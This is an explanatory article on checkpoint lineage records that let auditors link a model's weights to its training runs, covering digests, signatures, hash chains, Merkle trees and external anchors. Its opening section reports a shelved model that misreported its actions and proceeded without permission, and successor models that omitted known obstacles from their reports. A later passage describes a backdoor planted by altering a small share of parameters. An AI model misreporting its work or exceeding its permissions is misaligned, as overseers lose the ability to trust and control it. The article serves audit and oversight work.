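# Checkpoint lineage records: linking a model's weights to the training runs that produced them

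## What a checkpoint lineage records and why an auditor would want one

A checkpoint lineage records how a machine-learning model got its current weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. During training, developers save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. The lineage lists each checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint it came from, and the operation that changed one into the other. Developers keep these records for purposes such as recovering from a crash or tracing a fault to the stage of training that caused it. An auditor, someone outside the development team who checks the developer's account of a model, can use the lineage to see how much training two models share. Models with similar names may share nearly all of their training or none of it, and it is hard to tell which from their outputs alone.

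In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model showed more deception than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting which actions it had taken, and that it continued with tasks without asking for permission (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6 and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Seven weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

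Press reports do not establish whether the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is an ancestor of the released one, GPT-6.2 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model. That term normally means the model after the first and longest stage of training, before the later stages that turn it into an assistant. In that sense, OpenAI planned to return to a point before GPT-6.1 Astra and train again from there, which would make the shelved model a sibling of its successors. But journalists use the term loosely, and OpenAI could also have continued from the shelved weights, which would make GPT-6.1 Astra a parent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says "base architecture", which literally means the design of a network without any trained weights. All of these reports describe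 a plan from September, which GPT-6.2 Astra may or may not have followed.

The answer would matter for judging the new model. If reinforcement learning taught GPT-6.1 Astra to misreport its actions, a child would start with the habit but a sibling would not. If the habit goes back to the base model, both would start with it. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds a little like the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. The similarity could come from shared weights, from similar training data or reward rules applied to different weights, or from coincidence. A lineage record would at least show whether the models share weights, because it would name the checkpoint from which GPT-6.2 Astra's training began.

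### Weights, training steps and stages

A large language model is a network with billions of weights, which start at random values. In each training step, a program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error in the outputs. It then computes how a small change to each weight would affect that error (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a large model can take hundreds of thousands of these steps.

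The size of each nudge depends on more than the current batch. Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes), keeps two running averages for every weight w: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out a correction that matters mostly in the first steps, the update is

w_new = w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two programs that start from identical weights but hold different values of m and v will therefore take different steps, even on the same batch. These averages are the optimiser state. A developer who wants to resume training exactly where it stopped has to save them along with the weights, and also the position in the training data, the random seeds and the step count. All of this together is the full training state, and it is bulky. For a model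 of 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, the weights take 14 gigabytes, and the two averages, at 32 bits each, take another 56. That gives developers a reason to save only the weights for many checkpoints, which is enough to run the model but not to continue its training exactly.

A run is one execution of a training program under one configuration. A stage of training may take several runs, because machines fail and engineers restart from the last checkpoint, sometimes with changed settings.

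The first stage is usually pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it the same way on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever the grader rewards shapes the model, including things the developer never meant to reward, so an auditor may care a good deal about whether this stage took place. A common last operation before release is quantisation, which rounds each weight to a coarser value, for instance from 16 bits to 4, usually without further learning, so that the model costs less to run.

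### Digests, forks and merges

File names are poor identifiers for these files, because a name like "final_v2" can point to one file on Monday and another on Tuesday. A lineage record can use digests instead. A digest is a short string of fixed length that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a very common choice, gives a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and even the smallest change to the file gives one that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

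Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, or to reconstruct a file of weights from its digest. A developer can therefore publish a checkpoint's digest without revealing the weights. Publishing it commits the developer to that file, because anyone who is later given a different file can compute its digest and see the mismatch. Digests can also protect a whole record. If each entry contains the digest of the one before, a changed entry will no longer match the digest stored in the next entry. A Merkle tree allows a single digest to cover thousands of items. These methods make later changes to the record detectable, but they can't show whether an entry was false when the developer first wrote it.

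A checkpoint lineage is a directed graph. Its nodes are checkpoints, and its edges are operations, pointing from parent to child. A list would only be enough if training were one long run. Developers train from the same checkpoint more than once, which gives it several children (a fork). They also combine the weights of two or more checkpoints, often by averaging them, which gives the result several parents (a merge). The graph normally begins at a root checkpoint, the random initial weights, and it has no loops because no checkpoint can be its own ancestor.

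Product names are a bad guide to this graph. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's safety reports, shows GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Terra may descend from GPT-6 Astra, the two may share a parent, or the addendum may only mean that most of the same safety analysis applies.

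### A small example: 115 checkpoints

Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 200,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 2,000, starting with the random weights at step 0. That makes 101 checkpoints, P0 to P100. The developer runs two separate rounds of supervised fine-tuning from P100, one on programming and one on conversation, and saves six checkpoints in each (A1 to A6 and B1 to B6). It then averages A6 and B6 into a merged checkpoint M, quantises M, and releases the result, R.

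| Part of the graph | Checkpoints added | Edges added | Declared operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 1 | 0 | Random initialisation |
| P1 to P100 | 100 | 100 | Pretraining, 2,000 steps per edge |
| A1 to A6 | 6 | 6 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| B1 to B6 | 6 | 6 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| M | 1 | 2 | Merge of A6 and B6 |
| R | 1 | 1 | Quantisation |
| Total | 115 | 115 | |

A connected graph of 115 nodes with a single root and no merge would have 114 edges. M has two parents, which adds one edge. Every other checkpoint in the graph is an ancestor of R. Two routes lead from P0 to R, one through each branch, and each is 108 edges long.

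The developer declares that it used pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning. The auditor wants to know whether that is true of R. Suppose also that a regulator requires expensive extra tests for any model trained with reinforcement learning, so the developer could gain from a false declaration.

### Identity, ancestry, process, completeness

When this developer hands over its graph and declares that no reinforcement learning took place, it makes four claims that people often treat as one.

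Identity is the claim that both the file the auditor examines and the model customers use are R. An auditor who holds the file can check it in minutes by computing a digest. Checking the model customers use is harder if they reach it only through the developer's servers. Even so, the technical work is further along for identity than for the other claims. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. FAR.AI's account of the event, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proving which version of a model is running as both tractable with current methods and commercially useful. It also notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.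 Such proof is useful because evaluators' results may no longer apply if the running model differs from the one they tested.

Ancestry is the claim that the weights came from the stated checkpoints, with R coming from M, M from A6 and B6, and so on back to P0. This claim can be false even when identity holds. For example, the developer could fine-tune another company's published model and list 101 unrelated pretraining checkpoints as its ancestors, and every file would still match its digest.

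The process claim is that the declared training took place on each edge, with the stated data, objective and number of steps. Suppose the record for branch A lists answers written by hired experts, but the developer used answers copied from a competitor's chatbot. A1 to A6 still descend from P100, so the ancestry claim is true, but the process claim is false. An auditor with enough access can test an edge by replay, which means running the declared training again from the parent and comparing the result with the child. Evidence of process is less mature than evidence of identity. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists assurance of training processes under future research, and its example is evidence of how much computation a developer used, which is much less detailed than evidence of the data and objective.

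The fourth claim, completeness, is that nothing else shaped the model. Suppose the developer takes P100, gives it 400 steps of reinforcement learning, then carries out the declared fine-tuning and saves the result as A1. The released file is still R, A1 came from P100, and the declared fine-tuning happened, so the other three claims are true. Only completeness is false, and that is the claim the auditor asked about. Replaying that edge could expose the extra run, because fine-tuning alone would not lead from P100 to A1, but an auditor who only reads the record and checks the digests will find nothing wrong. The extra run could also have happened on any of the other 114 edges.

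Completeness is hard to prove because it means that nothing is missing from the record, and showing that every entry is true does not establish that. The same difficulty arises for whole companies. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems. A rival or a government that wanted to rely on such a pause would need evidence that certain training had not happened. The workshop's organisers expect strong demand for such evidence if developers or states ever agree to slow down together.

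According to the Astra reports, future GPT-6 models will use the same base model, which is a claim about ancestry, and OpenAI will use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, which is a claim about process. A reader could accept both claims and still not know whether the shelved weights are one of the checkpoints between that base model and the future models.

### Poor records and false ones

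Suppose the auditor finds that checkpoints P31 to P34 are missing from the graph. This can easily happen without any intent to mislead, for example if the team deleted old files to free up storage, or restarted after a machine failure with a different saving interval and didn't record the change. But a developer could also remove those checkpoints to hide an undeclared run.

An unexplained gap in a lineage record is only weak evidence that the developer is dishonest. If, hypothetically, 30% of honest developers and 40% of dishonest ones leave such a gap, finding one multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only 4/3. A competent deceiver may well leave fewer gaps than an honest team in a hurry, so a complete record is not strong evidence of honesty, and a gap may even count slightly in the developer's favour.

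If a developer is honest but careless, the auditor can use job logs, storage records and the engineers' recollections to fill in most of what the graph lacks, without needing to suspect the sources. A developer who means to deceive could have made all of these up. The auditor then needs evidence that is hard to fake, or that the developer committed to before it knew what anyone would ask, such as a digest lodged with an outside party during training. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a blog post by nacicankaya, addresses this second case and argues that outsiders need to be able to detect dishonesty about AI development without forcing developers to leak sensitive data.

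An honest developer also has two reasons to keep records that would stand up to the suspicious auditor. First, the dishonest party may be an employee. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists protection against insider threats and tampering among the reasons for a company to prove the integrity of its deployed model, and the same argument applies to the checkpoints behind that model. Second, oversight may be imposed after training has finished. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. If a court or regulator imposes such oversight, a developer can start committing to its checkpoints that day, but it cannot retroactively lodge digests for pretraining it finished the year before.

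## Identifying a checkpoint by the hash of its contents

A developer that wants to deposit a checkpoint's digest with an outside party during training has no single file to compute it from, because the weights are split across the memory of many accelerators, the processors (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. Suppose the audited developer's model has 405 billion weights at 16 bits each. It takes up 810 GB, about ten times the memory of one Nvidia H100, a common accelerator.

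### From accelerator memory to one digest

A model's weights are stored as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Each tensor has a name, a shape (such as 16,384 rows by 53,248 columns) and a number format. A model this large has roughly a thousand tensors. To save a checkpoint, each machine writes the pieces it holds to its own file, called a shard, because sending all 810 GB through one machine would delay the whole cluster.

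Writing a tensor to a file requires serialisation, which means turning it into a definite sequence of bytes. The program has to settle whether the numbers go row by row or column by column, and in which order the bytes of each number come. A hash function H can then compute a digest d for each tensor:

d = H(name, number format, shape, bytes)

The name, format and shape belong in the calculation because the same bytes mean something different in another format or shape. The program lists the names and digests in a manifest, sorts it by name, and hashes the manifest itself:

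D = H(name₁, d₁, name₂, d₂, …, nameₙ, dₙ)

D is the digest of the whole checkpoint. Changing a single bit of any tensor changes that tensor's d, and therefore D. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a similar procedure that hashes files instead of tensors. It adds an optional root hash over the list of file hashes so that other documents can refer to the model by one digest.

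The manifest is worth keeping alongside D because it shows where two checkpoints differ. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Behavioural tests could easily miss a change that small, but an auditor with the original manifest would see mismatched digests for exactly the tensors that changed.

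Splitting the hashing between machines can change D even when the weights are the same. SHA-256 reads its input in order, so the digest of a tensor can't be assembled from separate digests of its pieces. If 100 machines each hash their own shard, the manifest depends on the number of machines, and a restart on 128 would give a different D. One solution is to cut every tensor into slices of a fixed size, say 64 MB counted from its start, regardless of where the slices are stored in the cluster. The machines can then hash slices in parallel and still produce the same D.

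If a developer hashes a checkpoint's files a week after saving them, the digest can't show whether the files changed during that week. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its publication.

### Storing files under their digests

Content-addressed storage uses a file's digest as its address. A user requests a file by its digest and can recompute the digest on receipt to check that the right file arrived. Nobody can overwrite a file in place, because the changed version has a different digest and therefore a different address. Identical files have the same address, so the system stores only one copy.

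Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, works this way. It hosts more than 2 million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on reducing model storage, found that about 1.18 million of the site's 5.6 million model files were exact duplicates. Removing them would save nearly a petabyte (1,000 TB). Roughly a third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate, often because users had re-uploaded a model unchanged.

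Hashing whole files can only identify exact copies. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* gives the example of someone who edits one line of metadata in a file stored as GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Under Git LFS, Hugging Face's older system, the user had to upload the whole multi-gigabyte file again, and Hugging Face had to store both versions in full.

Hugging Face's *Deduplication* explains that the newer system, Xet, divides files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores only the chunks it does not already have. To choose where chunks end, Xet runs a rolling hash, a quick calculation over a small moving window of bytes, and ends a chunk wherever the result meets a set condition. Boundaries therefore move with the content, and an insertion usually affects only the chunks around it. If all chunks had the same length, inserting one byte at the start of a file would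 shift every later boundary and make every chunk look new. Each chunk gets its address from a separate cryptographic hash, which Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* bases on the BLAKE3 function. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) says that bundles of chunks and whole files have the same kind of address.

How much space this saves depends on how the models are related. *ZipLLM* reports that most of the repeated chunks inspected were tensor data, which suggests that related models share whole tensors. This would happen when a developer fine-tunes some layers and leaves the rest frozen. An earlier paper, *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024), found that duplicate layers made up only 5.72% of layer storage in a sample of 900 models.

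The storage saving would be close to zero for the pretraining checkpoints P0 to P100. A 64 KB chunk holds 32,768 weights at 16 bits each, and if any one of them changes, the whole chunk must be stored again. Even if 2,000 steps of training left 99.9% of the weights unchanged, with the changes scattered at random, the chance that a given chunk stayed the same would be 0.999 to the power of 32,768, or about 6 in a quadrillion.

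### Identical weights with different digests

Two files with different digests must differ, but they may still contain the same weights. For example, the number 1 is 3F80 in hexadecimal in bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for training, and 3F800000 in the ordinary 32-bit format. Both represent exactly 1, but a file that stores the weights in one format will have a different digest from a file that stores them in the other. Most other causes of such mismatches have even less to do with the weights.

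| Difference between two copies | Digest of the file or files | Canonical per-tensor digest |
|---|---|---|
| Edited metadata | Changes | Stays the same |
| Tensors in another order | Changes | Stays the same |
| Another number of shards | Changes | Stays the same |
| Another file format | Changes | Stays the same |
| Renamed or joined tensors | Changes | Changes |
| Another number format | Changes | Changes |

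A canonical form is a set of rules that leaves only one way to write the same content. The per-tensor procedure above becomes canonical once everyone agrees on the names, byte order and slice size, and the hash then doesn't depend on the packaging in the table's first four rows. If tensors have been renamed, the auditor needs a published list that maps the new names to the old ones. Some programs join several tensors into one for speed, and the auditor has to split these before hashing. Widening 16-bit numbers to 32 bits loses no information, so the auditor can convert them back and compare, but narrowing can't be reversed this way because it discards information.

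Current signing software does not hash tensors. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a widely promoted open-source tool, supports hashing only files and pieces of files, though its documentation mentions tensors as something a program could hash. A developer who repackages M without changing any weights will therefore get a new manifest.

Hashing the files as well is useful because a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example in which the user signs a model, deletes one small configuration file and sees verification fail. The weights are unchanged, so their canonical digest would still match. An auditor needs the canonical digest to check whether two sets of weights are the same, and the file manifest to check whether a customer has the complete released model.

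### Why a quantised release never matches its parent

In the example, the developer made the released model R by quantising M, which means rounding its weights. If the rounded values are 0.1 apart, both 0.234 and 0.187 become 0.2. R's weights therefore differ from M's, and so does its digest, even when both models are in canonical form. Nobody can recover M from R, because many different weights round to the same value.

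The auditor can restore the link by running the conversion again. This requires M, the same version of the conversion program with the same settings, and any sample text the method uses to choose its scales. If the program is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, the result should have the same digest as R. If a different processor or library rounds even a few borderline weights the other way, the digests will be completely different, and the auditor will have to compare the weights themselves to see how many differ.

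A match shows that M converts to R, but it doesn't prove that R came from M. A dishonest developer could start from R, add noise to each weight that is too small to cross a rounding boundary, and present the result as M. If the developer handled the scales carefully, converting this M would give R exactly. The match is much stronger evidence that R came from M if the developer committed to M's digest before the audit, or if the auditor can also recompute M from A6 and B6.

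### The cost of keeping 101 checkpoints

The weights of P0 to P100 alone take 101 × 810 GB, or about 82 TB. The full training state is much larger. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because 16-bit arithmetic can round small updates away. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1. The master copy takes 1.62 TB, and Adam's two running averages, also at 32 bits, take 3.24 TB. Together they add about 4.9 TB per checkpoint. The data position, seeds and step count add almost nothing.

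For hashing, suppose that one stream processes 2 GB per second, roughly what a recent server core can manage with built-in SHA-256 instructions.

| | Weights only | Full training state |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, one checkpoint | 810 GB | 5.67 TB |
| Storage, P0 to P100 | 82 TB | 573 TB |
| Hashing one checkpoint, one stream | 7 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Hashing one checkpoint, 100 shards in parallel | 4 seconds | 28 seconds |
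| Hashing P0 to P100, one stream | 11 hours | 80 hours |
| Hashing P0 to P100, 100 shards in parallel | 7 minutes | 48 minutes |

The parallel figures assume that data arrives at 200 GB per second. That rate is easier to reach if each machine hashes its shard while saving it than if an auditor reads everything back from disk. Either way, hashing takes very little time compared with a training run that lasts weeks.

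Hashing far more often might also be practical. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose hashing six tensors of intermediate results per layer at every training step, on the accelerators themselves. They give an overhead of 1.6 to 3.3% for one implementation and estimate 0.5 to 1.5% for an optimised one. They also propose storing the weights from every step in a rolling window. A window of 100 steps takes 81 TB for a 405-billion-parameter model. Storing all 200,000 steps of the example would take 162,000 TB, so a developer has to choose what to delete.

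If the developer keeps only digests, those for the 101 pretraining checkpoints take up 3,232 bytes. An auditor can check a surviving file against its digest. But once the last copy is gone, the digest shows only that the developer committed to some file, and the auditor cannot run that file, compare it with anything or start a replay from it.

Keeping the weights allows all of those things except, in most cases, an exact replay. If the auditor replayed training from P50 to P51 without Adam's averages, the result would not match P51 even if the record were true, so the auditor could not tell from the mismatch whether the developer had lied.

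The edge from P100 to A1, where 400 steps of reinforcement learning were hidden in the earlier example, may be an exception. Developers often start fine-tuning with a fresh optimiser, whose averages are zero. If this developer did so, an auditor can begin a replay with only the weights of P100, the data, the settings and the seeds. The last checkpoint of each stage is therefore especially valuable to an auditor, even without its optimiser state.

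A compromise is to keep the full state of every tenth pretraining checkpoint, only the weights of the other 90, and digests of the full state for all 101. This takes about 135 TB instead of 573. To test the edge from P17 to P18, the auditor would replay training from P10, check the regenerated state at P17 against its digest, and continue to P18. This requires computing eight segments instead of one, and training must be deterministic or the regenerated state will not match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the same choice between keeping everything and replaying from durable checkpoints. They also list what the developer must commit to for a replay, including the state of the optimiser and data loader and the numerical precision.

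### What a signature on a model covers

Anyone can compute a digest, so showing who stands behind a file also requires a digital signature. The signer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has adopted for models. The manifest lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list, so nobody can swap a single file without detection.

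Private keys can leak, so Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets developers sign models without storing one. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a Sigstore paper, explains that a person or an automated training job proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log from which nothing can be deleted, and a company can check this log for signatures it did not authorise. Each entry has a timestamp, so it is also independent evidence that a digest existed by that date. Developers can run a private log instead, but then they control the evidence themselves.

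The signer is not always the organisation that trained the model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, in which the signature carried the uploader's identity. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue. One of its illustrations shows the "signed" badge on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA can vouch for the files it published, but its signature isn't evidence of how Meta trained the model.

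The same limit applies when a developer signs its own model. CoSAI separates integrity claims, which tie a model to a digest, from provenance claims, which state the process and inputs that produced it. Current tools mainly support integrity claims, and Sigstore calls trusted provenance for machine learning a future step. Signed build records can carry provenance claims, but a developer can sign false ones. CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that signer less once they discover the falsehood. If the developer in the example signs R and declares that it used no reinforcement learning, the signature will verify whether or not the 400 hidden steps took place.

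Adoption of model signing has been uneven. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC since March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing tool that April, but its developers still labelled version 1.1.1 as alpha software in October. The most detailed count for Hugging Face is older and covers signatures on individual changes to a repository (commits) rather than on whole models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that users had signed only 1,240 of 2.02 million commits in 2023, and that only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a site for Java software, 97.1% of files were signed, probably because the site requires signatures.

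Buyers may also start pressing developers to sign their models. Help Net Security reports that in October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. That advice concerns the files a company receives. CoSAI goes further and asks producers to sign every model they derive from another, by fine-tuning, quantisation or any other method. If a developer signs only at publication, the auditor has a signature for R but none for the other 114 checkpoints.

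## Linking successive checkpoints with hash chains and Merkle trees

Even if the developer signed all 115 checkpoints, nothing would connect the signed statements to one another. The developer could leave out P31 or change the order, and every remaining signature would still verify. The developer commits to the checkpoints' ancestry only if each checkpoint's record contains the digest of its parent's record.

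### The contents of a chained record

For a single line of training such as P0 to P100, the digest of record number t is

h_t = H(h_{t−1}, weights_t, optimiser_t, data_t, code_t, step_t)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Every field except the step number is itself a digest, so a record takes up less than 200 bytes however large the checkpoint is.

| Field | What it covers | What the developer could change later if it were missing |
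|---|---|---|
| h_{t−1} | The preceding record | The order of the records, or whether one exists at all |
| weights_t | The weights at the end of the segment | The weights |
| optimiser_t | Optimiser state, random seeds and data position | The starting state for an exact replay |
| data_t | The training examples used in the segment, in order | The account of what the model learned from |
| code_t | The training program and its settings, including the objective | Whether the segment was fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
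| step_t | The number of training steps so far | The claimed length of the segment |

Separate fields for the weights and the optimiser state are useful because, if one digest covered both, nobody could check the weights against the record after the developer deleted the optimiser state to save space. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for checking training step by step, also commits to parameters, optimiser state and data separately.

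The data field has to cover the content of the training examples, not just their identifiers. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chained training ledger for buyers and sellers of training data. Each entry holds the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, evaluation scores and a commitment to the parameters. The ledger's digest for the whole dataset is computed from the document identifiers. Unless those identifiers depend on the documents' text, a developer could substitute a different document under the same identifier without changing the digest.

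A digest can also reveal its content if that content is short or predictable. An outsider who knows everything in a configuration except the learning rate can hash the configuration with each of a thousand plausible values and see which digest matches. The usual defence, which Xu and colleagues use for their parameter commitments, is to add a random number (a nonce) before hashing and reveal it only to the auditor.

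### Changing the middle one of three records

This example uses the records of A1, A2 and A3, the first three checkpoints of the programming branch. A2's data field correctly covers answers copied from a competitor's chatbot, but the developer later wants to change it to cover answers by hired experts instead. The digests below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Record | Parent digest inside the record | Its own digest | Its own digest after the change to A2 |
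|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7c1e | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| A2 | 3f9a | b802 | e46c |
| A3 | b802 | 51d7 | 51d7, but its parent digest no longer matches A2 |

The new data field changes A2's digest from b802 to e46c, while A3 still contains b802. The developer can repair this by writing e46c into A3, but that changes A3's digest, so A4 no longer matches. The repair has to continue through A5, A6 and M to R. Anyone who kept R's original digest will see that the digest has changed, even if they have never seen A2's record.

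### Merges and forks

A graph needs only one change to the formula, which is to replace the single parent digest with a list:

h = H(list of parent digests, weights, optimiser, data, code, step)

P0 has an empty parent list. M lists the digests of A6 and B6, and its code field covers the averaging program and the proportions used. Averaging uses no training data or optimiser, so those fields hold a fixed marker for "none". A fork needs no special record. P100 is a fork because A1 and B1 both list it as their parent.

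A record can only contain a digest that already exists, so nobody can construct a loop in which two checkpoints are each other's ancestors. P100's record also can't list its children, because the developer hadn't trained them when it wrote the record. An auditor who starts from R can therefore follow the parent digests back to every ancestor but can't discover other descendants of those ancestors. R's digest would be the same even if the developer had trained a third branch from P100 and abandoned it.

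The parent digests also don't show the order of the two branches, such as whether the developer trained A3 before B3. To establish the order, the developer can add every record, including those of abandoned branches, to a single log as it creates them. A Merkle tree is a convenient way to commit to such a log.

### A Merkle tree over eight checkpoints

Suppose the log holds the records of P0 to P7. The developer hashes each record to get eight leaves, L0 to L7. It then hashes the leaves in pairs and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one digest, the Merkle root, is left.

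```
                    root
             /                \
         N0123                N4567
        /     \              /     \
      N01     N23          N45     N67
     /  \     /  \         /  \    /  \
    L0  L1   L2  L3       L4  L5  L6  L7
```

The calculation for the right half is

L5 = H(0, record of P5)

N45 = H(1, L4, L5)

N4567 = H(1, N45, N67)

root = H(1, N0123, N4567)

and the left half works the same way. The 0 and 1 at the front keep leaves and inner nodes apart. Without them, a cheat could take the two digests that make up an inner node and pass them off as a record.

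To prove that P5's record is in the log, the developer gives the auditor the record and an inclusion proof made up of three digests, L4, N67 and N0123. The auditor hashes the record to get L5, combines it with L4 to get N45, combines that with N67 to get N4567, and finally combines N0123 with N4567. If the result equals the root, the record is in the log. The auditor also needs P5's position, to know which digest goes on the left at each step. To fake a proof for a record that isn't in the log, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

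The proof's length depends on the number of levels in the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. For the example's 115 nodes, a proof needs at most 7 digests, or 224 bytes, because 115 is less than 2⁷. A log with a million per-step records needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

A plain hash chain requires much larger proofs than a Merkle tree. To show that the first of a million records is included in the latest digest, the developer would have to hand over all the later records, about 170 MB. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach (2009) found in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving the log contained one randomly chosen event might take 800 MB with a chain but took 3 KB with their tree.

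All 115 records together take up only about 20 KB, so the saving in size hardly matters. But a tree also lets a developer show an auditor one record and keep the others secret. The same method works within a checkpoint. If the weights field is a Merkle root over the 64 MB slices of the weights, the developer needs only about 14 digests to prove that a single slice belongs to an 810 GB model. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, publishes only the Merkle roots of such large objects.

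Xu and colleagues duplicate the last node when a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, so a list of documents a, b, c has the same root as a, b, c, c. The root alone therefore doesn't determine the number of documents. The website certificate standard described below avoids this by splitting the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, which makes some branches shorter than others. If R is the last of the 115 entries, its inclusion proof needs only 4 digests.

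### Showing that a log has only grown

Each new record changes the Merkle tree's root. Suppose an auditor noted the root when the log held six records, P0 to P5, and the developer presents a new root when it holds eight. A consistency proof lets the auditor check that the first six records are still the same without going through every record added since the first visit, as they would have to with a plain hash chain.

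The two roots are

old root = H(1, N0123, N45)

new root = H(1, N0123, H(1, N45, N67))

and the proof consists of N0123, N45 and N67. The auditor combines the first two to check the old root, and all three to check the new one. If the developer had altered P2's record between the two visits, N0123 would have changed, and no three digests would produce both roots.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies these proofs for public logs of website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the genuine site. The logs can't stop a certification authority from issuing a certificate to an impostor, but the site's real owner can find it there and object. The specification is still experimental, though it notes that the mechanism could log any binary data. A consistency proof needs at most one more digest than the tree has levels,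 so at most 8 digests (256 bytes) for 115 records and 21 (672 bytes) for a million.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) sought a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. They proposed a service that would issue timestamps in a chain, each including a digest from the one before. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) added trees, which cut the work of checking a timestamp from N steps to about log N. Crosby and Wallach then addressed the problem of a log whose only author is untrusted, which an auditor also faces, and introduced a tree that can prove consistency between versions. Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same.

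### Why a private chain needs an anchor

A developer that keeps the log to itself can still rewrite it. It can alter A2's data field, recompute the later records in a fraction of a second, and build a new tree. The new history will pass every check that the old one passed. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* that someone can delete, edit or regenerate an unprotected training log without leaving any evidence.

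In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, a forger would also have to fake the timestamps issued to other customers, who hold their own copies. The only fraud they find possible is a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. When a developer logs only its own training, no other customers hold copies, so it can fake the whole chain with almost no effort.

An anchor solves this by placing a copy of the latest digest with someone outside the developer's control. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows photographs of its current hash printed in the New York Times. To change an earlier timestamp unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the printed copies too. Bayer and colleagues suggest that a company could chain its own records privately and send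 only a summary digest to an outside service at regular intervals. The developer in the example could likewise send its Merkle root to a regulator or the public signing log described earlier. Chen and colleagues put the root on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of, and keep the underlying logs private.

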